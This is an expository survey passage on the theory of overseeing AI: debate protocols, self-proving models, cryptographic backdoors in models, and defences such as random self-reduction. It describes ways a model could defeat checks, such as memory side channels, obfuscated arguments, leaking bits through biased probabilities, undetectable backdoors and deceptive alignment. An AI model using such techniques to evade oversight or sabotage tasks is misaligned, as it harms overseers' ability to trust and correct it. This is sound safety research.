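The most serious limitation for overseeing AI is that soundness fails if the prover has any memory outside the snapshot. An AI agent that can write to a file or message another copy of itself could leave a note about the first question, read it after the restore, and adjust its next answer. The snapshot must also include the source of the AI's random numbers. An overseer can probably meet these conditions for a model running in a sealed machine, but doing so would be much harder for an agent that browses the web. An overlooked channel would break the guarantee, as a side channel breaks encryption. The theorem covers every strategy the AI can compute, but it assumes that the restore erases the AI's memory of the first question, which ordinary computer security has to ensure.

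### Training a model to prove its answers

An AI system must also be able to produce these proofs. In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is correct.

For example, a model might claim that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, so none is larger than 6. A claim of 12 would fail the first check because 12 doesn't divide 30, and a claim of 3 would fail the second because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

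Chen and colleagues describe this approach as relaxing completeness but keeping standard soundness. The model has to succeed only on typical inputs, but the verifier must resist every false claim on every input. This division makes sense because training can make a model good on average but can't guarantee anything about a particular answer. If training goes badly, the verifier rejects more correct answers but doesn't accept more wrong ones. Amit and colleagues worked with problems that already had interactive proofs, so their models don't by themselves solve the problem of human judgment.

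### What the proof certifies

All of these protocols require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even though it lacks the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could work for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, which include many of the tasks people most want advanced AI to do.

For the patch writer, the proof certifies that the company's review procedure, given the engineer's answers, would approve this patch. If the AI has written a flaw that the engineer can't recognise, the engineer would answer yes, and the AI can prove its claim without lying. Robustness protects against false reports of the engineer's opinion, but not against the engineer's own mistakes. The AI may also have chosen this patch, for reasons of its own, from a thousand that would pass.

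The guarantee covers one answer to one question, and it is strong because it doesn't depend on who gives the answer or why. For the same reason, passing the check is not evidence about the model's goals. A model whose goal is to sabotage the company can multiply matrices correctly and prove it every time, then sabotage a task that doesn't require a proof.

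## What does debate between two AI systems guarantee when their computing power is limited?

With a single prover, the overseer has to look for false answers itself by asking random questions. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which wins by finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

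*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer disputes a single call to a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version the servers run without understanding the rest of the change.

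The complete case for the change might be a huge tree of claims, objections and replies, but the judge follows only one path through it. If both sides argue well, that path can be enough for the judge to decide correctly. Similarly, a beginner can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, without understanding the moves. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they regard this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each kind of task.

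### Counting primes with a weak judge

In a mathematical version of debate, an efficient algorithm replaces the human judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and they repeat this with that half.

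| Range | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to do a few additions and check whether 15 is prime. For numbers up to 2^n, the debate takes about n rounds, while the best direct method known in 2018 took about 2^(n/2) steps.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. Alice's claim is true exactly when

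there is an x1 such that for every x2 there is an x3 such that … the judge accepts (x1, x2, x3, …),

where Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements and Bob the even-numbered ones. This result relativizes, because the last question can be an ordinary one for a person to answer. But Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem puts no limit on either debater's computing power.

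### One debater has to be honest

The theorem makes two promises:

- If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that wins against every strategy Bob could use.
- If the claim is false, Bob has a strategy that wins against every strategy Alice could use.

Each guarantee covers every strategy of the dishonest side, as a cryptographic definition would, but only if the other side plays its winning strategy. If Alice makes a false claim and Bob lets it pass, the judge accepts it. Chiesa and colleagues call the honesty of one debater a "strong assumption", and the single-prover protocols do not need it. The scoring gives Bob a reason to object, since he wins only if Alice loses, but this helps only if training has produced a Bob that plays to win and can find the error.

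### Flaws that are easy to plant and hard to find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that had appeared in experiments with debate, which she called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice claims that 9,379 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and 99. She divides those numbers into ten ranges (2–9, 10–19 and so on) and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob knows that she is wrong. If 9,379 were prime, dividing 2^9378 by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 4,605. That calculation takes only about a dozen squarings, but it doesn't reveal a divisor, so Bob still doesn't know which of the ten claims is false. (It is the one about 80–89, because 9,379 = 83 × 113.)

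With a number this small, Bob can try every possible divisor. If the number is instead the product of two secret 1024-bit primes, he can still use a few thousand multiplications to show that it isn't prime, but finding a divisor means breaking RSA. Alice can easily write down her ten claims, and she doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. If Bob guesses, he has to choose the right range about 308 times in a row, with a one in ten chance each time.

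In this example the judge could run the remainder test and ignore the debate. That won't work when Bob's evidence is something the judge can't check, such as a sense that similar code usually fails. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he says there is an error he can't locate. A dishonest Bob could say the same about 9,377, which is prime, and the judge couldn't tell the two debates apart.

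In cryptography, a limit on computation protects honest users because the attacker has to solve the hard problem. In debate, the honest debater has to solve a hard problem chosen by the dishonest one. Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that Bob, the honest debater, can factor any number. If both debaters have limited computing power, the honest one may lose even though they are equally capable and both know that the claim is false.

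### Writing out every step

One way to help Bob is to make every step of Alice's argument easy to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this with a method in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially many. In this method, called *cross-examination*, Alice writes out the whole computation behind her claim, one small step at a time. Bob recomputes each step from the ones before it and points to any that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of a million steps, Bob does roughly a million steps of work, however powerful Alice is. He can catch any false conclusion because it needs at least one false step.

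The judge has to read very few bits. In a circuit with s gates, Bob needs log2(s) bits to identify a wrong gate, and the judge then reads three more, the gate's two inputs and its output. The total for a million gates is 23 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, is enough for every problem that debate with an efficient judge can settle.

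No judge can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions, so the judge must read about 20 bits to be able to reach any position in a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs to read roughly 20 bits of an input that size, whatever the problem, but their theorem allows a constant multiple of that number. For example, if checking the debate takes a circuit with 10^12 gates, the bound is 43. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds without that assumption.

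Human judgment complicates cross-examination, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the 2023 protocol for this case. At each step Alice reports a probability, such as a 70% chance that an engineer would say yes, and a random number that neither debater controls turns it into a yes or a no. Bob can stop the debate and dispute one of these probabilities, and the judge settles the dispute by asking the question many times.

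The number of times a question must be asked depends on K, which measures how far small errors in the individual probabilities can shift the final result, but not on the length of the computation. With the constants in this version, one question must be asked roughly 20 million times even when K = 1. Those constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a practical version could presumably use much smaller ones.

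The main drawback of cross-examination is that Alice has to write everything down. For a code change, she would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and there are six levels, she has to write out a million of them, whereas the original kind of debate follows one path through the six levels.

### Estimating instead of accusing

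Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the short path but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. Alice, the *prover*, has to show that they are wrong. She begins by saying whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
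2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The larger his error, the larger the amount.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

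In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. Rewards are also larger in later rounds, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice claims again that 9,379 is prime. Bob is sure that it isn't, but he has no idea where the divisor is. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which matches his opening estimate. (If he had given ten independent chances of 90%, the chance that all ten are true would have been 35%, and Alice could have profited from the inconsistency.)

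Alice picks a range and splits it into single numbers, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of not being a divisor. If she has checked that her number isn't a divisor and says that 99% is too low, she gains only 0.01. If she picks a number at random and says that 99% is too high, she loses 0.01 about 99 times in a hundred and gains 0.99 once, for an average of zero. She therefore gains almost nothing by planting a flaw that she can't find herself.

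An honest Alice can run into the same problem. Suppose she correctly claims that 9,377 is prime, and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. All her subclaims are true, but the most she can show at the end is that he was off by 0.01. The protocol can reward her properly only if her conclusion doesn't depend on every subclaim being right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because 66 of 99 studies support it. An adversary must reverse at least 17 of the 66 to overturn the majority. If it picks 17 at random, each of the 66 has about a one in four chance of being wrong but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is about 4. The argument about 9,377 has ρ = 10, because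 an error in any one of its ten subclaims overturns it.

### For every Alice, some Bob

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error, caused by the way it defined stability. Three cryptographers and complexity theorists who then joined the project (Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun) found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. For a debate with d levels, leaving out some small failure probabilities, it has two parts:

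- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however powerful.
- For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η.

An Alice who is correct 60% of the time can earn only about 60% as much as one who is always correct, provided she faces a suitable Bob.

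In the second part, Bob's strategy can depend on Alice's. A guarantee with that order is almost no use for a cipher, but it is more useful in training, where Bob can keep adapting to Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also state the result as a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob replies as well as he can, and Alice can't do better by committing to a different strategy. If nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can find and answer, then at every such equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This also holds for approximate equilibria, as long as they are within ε/ρ^(d+1).

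Bob needs more computation than Alice. The theorem gives him a circuit of size proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call his effort comparable to hers, because they treat q as a small constant. In practice the difference could be enormous. With ten subclaims, q · 2^(3q) is about 10^10. If ρ is 4, d is 6 and ε is 1%, the equilibrium result requires η to be about 6 × 10^−7, and dividing by η² multiplies the size by almost 3 × 10^12. These figures are upper bounds, and a smaller Bob may be good enough.

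The proof also shows that Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him, as with the program that prints a SHA-256 collision. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. If Alice's behaviour distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them slightly to remove the difference, then repeats the process. After at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments, Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth by more than δ. The resulting circuit is fairly small, but each adjustment requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Ordinary training, which uses human verdicts on finished debates, would have to find something close to this Bob.

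### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

The objection that the obfuscation problem remains is strongest against Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability requirement. If the only argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, she loses even when both debaters know that the claim is true. The protocol can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both.

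Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede this and say their protocol mitigates the problem. They reply that only usefulness depends on stability. A dishonest Alice still can't benefit from an unstable argument, so it is safe to reject one by mistake. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgments. For mathematical proofs, which do depend on every step, they suggest using software such as Lean.

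The reply is convincing when the evidence is cumulative, as in a review of many studies. It is less convincing for patches, because a single hidden flaw is enough to make a patch bad. The robust single-prover protocols face the same difficulty. Unless Alice can supply overlapping tests, the protocol will reject her good patches along with the bad ones.

### Checking in proportion to sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring the ones that matter most, and the debate continues from there. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

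The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If 66 of 99 studies are in favour, changing the majority takes at least 17 errors among the 66, so each of those gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is about 4. If 50 of 99 are in favour, a single error among the 50 is enough, so each of those gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

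If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she has answered wrongly have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong, so Alice gains nothing by obfuscating. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are six levels, this bound is 1 in 4,096, so about 19,000 debates are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. Checking every subclaim at the bottom of the tree would take 99^6, or nearly 10^12, human judgments.

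Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. As before, Alice must be able to find a suitable argument and answer its subclaims. Bob's part is also so mechanical that the overseer could presumably run it as an ordinary program, so nobody would have to assume that a second AI system is honest.

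Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions to be right 99% of the time, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. Suppose a patch is safe only if a million separate places are all safe, arranged as six levels of ten. Then ρ^d is 10^6, or a million, so checking a random sample instead of every place reduces the number of questions by almost nothing. Progress on claims like this would need a further assumption about human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use human judgment the way Shamir's theorem uses a formula.

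### Leaking information through true statements

Alice also has some freedom in how she argues for a correct verdict. In an example from Holland and colleagues, she has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and she chooses evidence that also suggests the owners neglected the bridge. Her claim and her evidence are both true, but she has told the judge something that wasn't part of the question.

This analysis uses the version of cross-examination in which Alice reports probabilities. To leak a secret bit, she raises every reported probability by a small amount Δ if the bit is 1 and lowers it by Δ if the bit is 0. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is now 150K rounded up, an honest Bob will almost never object and her chance of winning barely changes. The information she leaks grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until she has revealed the whole bit. For K = 1, the limit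 on Δ is 1/2,400, so the leak becomes substantial after roughly six million steps, ignoring constants.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also dispute Alice's average error over her last N reports. The threshold for detecting a consistent bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the judge has to recheck N steps instead of one. The change limits one way of leaking information, but they do not claim that it keeps debate transcripts confidential.

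### No strategy succeeds, or no strategy pays

Soundness in a single-prover proof means that the verifier almost always rejects a false claim. Li and colleagues' result also concerns whether false claims are rejected, provided someone follows Bob's instructions, although a single debate catches very few of them. The equilibrium result for prover-estimator debate concerns rewards. A dishonest Alice can still give false answers, but once Bob has adapted to her, she gets a lower reward than an honest Alice would.

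That difference matters only if training brings Alice very close to the best reward available. In the earlier example, with ρ at 4, six levels and ε at 1%, she has to be within about 6 × 10^−7 of it, while the reward for the final round alone can be as high as 1. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, would find such equilibria. They also warned that training might be unstable, because both debaters could learn to be honest, lose the ability to refute lies for lack of practice, and then start losing to dishonest strategies again.

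Bob's training must also keep pace with Alice's, or a dishonest Alice may earn as much as an honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded, but a high reward is reassuring only if Bob is playing close to his best reply to Alice, which may be hard to establish. The result is also an average over questions, so an Alice who is wrong on 1% of them could be wrong on the ones where errors do the most damage.

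Irving and colleagues proposed training a system with debate, then accepting its answers in use without running debates. Nothing would then check the individual answers. The overseer has to assume that a system which answered honestly when an opponent could expose a dishonest answer will also do so without an opponent, and the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover that case. Running debates in use would provide a check, but at 19,000 debates per claim in the example above, few claims would be important enough to justify that many.

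## When does computational hardness protect hidden behaviour instead of the overseer?

An overseer who inspects a finished model may have to solve the hard problem, as an honest debater sometimes does. A reduction can show that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden flaw, just as it can show that none can read a secret message.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can detect certain behaviours planted in a model. Vaikuntanathan cites a 2025 result by Gluch, Goldwasser and three co-authors, which implies that an overseer can't rely only on filters that are much weaker than the model they guard.

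Both results show that bad models of a certain kind exist. They don't show that any particular trained model is one of them, or that nobody could find the flaw if it were. How the flaw got there also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who can only tamper with the training data, so the model has to learn the planted behaviour from examples. If the rule for recognising the planted inputs is efficiently learnable, then under the paper's other assumptions a defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used.

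An overseer also may not need to find the flaw in advance. It may be enough to notice when somebody uses the flaw, or to make it harmless without finding it.

### A game with a random trigger

Suppose a company buys a program that labels patches as harmful or harmless, and the supplier may have altered it to approve one particular harmful patch. Such an alteration is a *backdoor*, and the input that sets it off is the *trigger*. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives:

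1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. Each function in the class answers yes or no.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of random inputs.
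4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender receives a complete description of the function, and can draw more random inputs and label them with the function. A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

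The attacker has to choose f before the trigger x* is drawn, because otherwise detection could be impossible. For example, the class might contain a million functions, each of which returns yes for exactly one of a million possible inputs. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose an f that returns yes only for x* and an f* that returns yes only for some other random input. This would in effect remove a backdoor from f instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would get a function that returns yes for one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

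If the attacker has to commit to f first, f will almost certainly output "no" on a random trigger, so the altered function must output "yes" on it. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that produces a "yes" and will almost always win.

### How flexible the functions are

Without limits on the defender's computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. (For intervals it is 2 and not 3, because an interval can't contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.)

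Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is larger,

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works when the attacker can change much less than 1/d of the inputs.

The defence fails otherwise. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways, and f labels them at random. Changing the trigger's label alters f on only 1/d of the inputs and gives another random labelling, so the defender can do no better than guess.

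When ε is smaller, the defender can work out what the label should be. Suppose d is 10 and the attacker may change one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input being checked. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an error rate of at most d/m when given m − 1 examples, or about 1 in 20,000 here. There is up to a one in five chance that the sample includes an input the attacker changed, which could spoil the prediction. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's answer. With enough repetitions, the defence fails at most about 0.015% of the time.

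The trigger must be random here too, because the error rate of 1 in 20,000 is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input that the learning algorithm always gets wrong.

### Learnable classes have efficient defences

The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth method takes exponential time, but the defender can use any efficient learning algorithm instead. A class is efficiently *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Every efficiently PAC learnable class also has an efficient defence, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial. For a failure rate of 1%, the proof uses 922 votes.

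A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can query a random oracle. Take a class of 2^n functions whose outputs all come from the oracle. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them, because its outputs on some inputs reveal nothing about its outputs on others. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function f* close enough to the original f, and the defender wins without doing anything.

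That example is contrived. One central open problem listed by The Alignment Project is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits with few layers as a candidate. Such circuits are not efficiently learnable under a standard hardness assumption, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

### When the defender faces the hard problem

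Efficient defence is impossible for circuits in general if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour produced a given scrambled version. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such a method from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

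If both assumptions hold, an attacker can change the function's answer on the trigger alone in such a way that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof is a hybrid argument, like the ones for encryption, showing that any efficient defender who could recognise the trigger would also break one of the two cryptographic tools.

A defender with unlimited time would nearly always win this game. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions, which is polynomial for these circuits, and the attacker changes only one input in 2^n. So dε is tiny, and the voting method would work if the defender had enough time to run it. Only the limit on the defender's computation protects the backdoor. An algorithm that broke the underlying assumptions would remove this obstacle for the overseer, though it would be bad for encryption.

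The result concerns the class as a whole. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like the one in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, so that nobody can work out what it does. The Alignment Project asks whether such hardness results would change for models in which a small, understandable circuit calls on less well understood parts, since most encryption methods need large circuits.

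### Looking at how the answer was computed

For decision trees, the defender can use a much faster method than relearning the function. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' defence for trees with uniformly random inputs only counts the tests made on the given input, which takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

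Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on at most 2^−40 of all inputs. If the original tree reads a bits of the trigger and the altered tree reads b, then any input that matches the trigger on all of those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees' answers differ on it too. At least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs match in this way, so a + b must be at least 40.

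The original tree probably accounts for little of that. A leaf that takes 20 or more questions to reach receives at most 2^−20 of random inputs, so even 1,000 such leaves together receive only about 0.1%. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 20, which means b is above 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes the tree at least 20 questions. This will miss at most about 0.1% of triggers and flag at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

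Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the structure of the function in this way. Extending the idea to other kinds of function may be difficult. For formulas built from logical operations, a defence could check whether any operation receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input that this check misses, because on random inputs each operation receives every combination at least one time in eight. Simplifying the formula first would expose this backdoor, so a more sophisticated mechanistic defence might still work.

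### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the altered function to the deceptive one, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. Developers can run a monitor alongside the model, so catching the trigger when it arrives is a reasonable goal in this case.

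Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has a weakness, because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment. The trigger depends on the network's design and training data, and it could consist of exactly the inputs on which a defence based on learning fails. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training more models on its outputs might well reproduce the deception. A mechanistic defence looks more promising, because it could detect the part of the computation that determines that the model is no longer in training.

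The game also leaves out an advantage that overseers have, which is that developers have the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the negative result for circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like versions of the game in which the defender has more information about how the function was made.

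### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them and does no harm if there are none, and credits the comparison to Zamir. The method relies on *random self-reduction*, which means computing a function at one input from its values at random inputs. The argument that discrete logarithms can't be hard for only a few inputs used the same idea.

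Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and an attacker supplies a version that is right everywhere except at x = 5, where it gives 0 instead of 35. To find the correct value at 5, we pick a random r, say 20, and subtract the supplied function's value at r from its value at 5 + r. The supplied function gives 74 at 25 and 39 at 20, and the difference is 35.

More generally, suppose a function is linear except on 1% of its inputs, and we compute

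f(x + r) − f(r)

for a random r. In modular arithmetic, r and x + r are each uniformly random, whatever x is. Each has a 1% chance of being one of the bad inputs, so the result is right with probability at least 98%. This holds at every x, including inputs where the supplied function is always wrong. If we repeat the calculation with eleven independent values of r and take the majority answer, it is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

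A common defence called *randomized smoothing* also combines several answers from the model, but it queries the model on inputs close to x. An attacker who wants to control the answer at x can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy. The attacker can't do the same against random self-reduction, because each query looks like an ordinary random input.

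Under the security definition, the defender specifies what a clean model would be for each task, without reference to the model the attacker supplies. Removal is secure if, for every supplied model that is accurate enough on average, the result is essentially the same as the clean model. The attacker's choice among those models therefore makes almost no difference to the final answers. The definition puts no limit on the attacker's computation, and the theorems need no hardness assumption.

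They need the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on random labelled examples. They also need the correct answers to have a known kind of structure. The defender generally has to assume this, but the assumption is about the task, which the attacker doesn't control.

This setting differs from the random-trigger game in several ways:

| | Recognising a random trigger | Removing a backdoor |
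|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the input to be judged | chance | the attacker |
| What the defender sees of the model | its full description | only its answers |
| What the defender must do | say whether the input is the trigger | give an answer the attacker can barely influence |

### Which functions the removal theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems for three kinds of function.

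The first takes strings of n bits and is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Every parity must have a weight of at least some threshold τ. An accurate model must give noticeable weight to the same parities, wherever its errors are, so the defender can find them by querying the model and then estimate their weights from fresh data. The result no longer depends on which model the attacker supplied.

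This covers decision trees of depth at most log2(n). For these trees, cleaning the model takes polynomial time, while the fastest known way of learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. But the supplied model has to be very accurate. With n = 100, the theorem allows it to be wrong on at most one input in 360,000.

The second kind is a linear function of n real numbers. The simple trick fails here because x + r may lie outside the range of allowed inputs, and its distribution depends on x. The defender instead draws two points on a straight line with x, each uniformly random on its own. It queries the model at both points, extrapolates linearly to estimate the value at x, repeats this several times, and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about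 n examples. But random points tend to be far from x, so extrapolation magnifies small errors in the model's answers. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the supplied model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 1,000, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the result.

The third kind is polynomials of degree k. For these, the defender uses k + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, where n is the number of variables. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, this factor is roughly 7 × 10^11, ignoring constants.

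All of these theorems are far from applying to language models. They require inputs to be uniformly distributed over bit strings or a convex region, but the prompts people write are not close to uniform. Also, nobody knows of a linear function or low-degree polynomial that gives the right response to a prompt.

The correct answers must also have some structure. If they are completely random, the answers to other inputs give no information about the answer at x, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a model then takes about as much data as learning from scratch. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes the theory as protecting a very well-behaved classifier against a tiny change, and asks how anyone could efficiently train such a classifier in the first place.

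Vaikuntanathan has suggested that language models may have a usable structure of their own. A model's predictions can be written as a table with a row for every possible opening text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that continuation after that opening. Recent papers have found that such tables are close to *low-rank*, which means that a few rows can be combined to approximate many others. In one example, the row for the opening of a children's story was approximately a weighted sum of the rows for three nonsense phrases. This might make it possible to compute a model's response to a suspicious prompt from its responses to unrelated ones. So far this is only a suggestion, and the removal theorems require structure in the correct answers, whereas these papers measured it in the models.

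### Recognising bad inputs or answering them safely

In the example with 7x modulo 101, correcting the answer also reveals the trigger. The supplied function returns 0 but the correction gives 35, so something is wrong at that input. Removal and detection seem to happen together here, once the trigger arrives.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies when this is true in general. In its setting, an honest developer trains a model and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs meant to make it fail. To defend by *detection*, the developer must flag the batch if the model gets too much of it wrong. To defend by *mitigation*, the developer may answer by another method, but must either answer nearly all of the batch correctly or flag it. Both defences may flag ordinary inputs only rarely. All parties are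 limited to polynomial time, and the developer can keep some information secret from the attacker.

For classification, where each input has exactly one correct answer, a task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. A developer who can detect bad batches can mitigate by using the model's own answers and flagging the batches on which it fails. A developer who can mitigate can detect bad batches by comparing the safe answers with the model's. If they differ on many inputs, the model must be wrong about many of them, unless the safe answers are wrong. In that case, the mitigation would normally have flagged the batch already.

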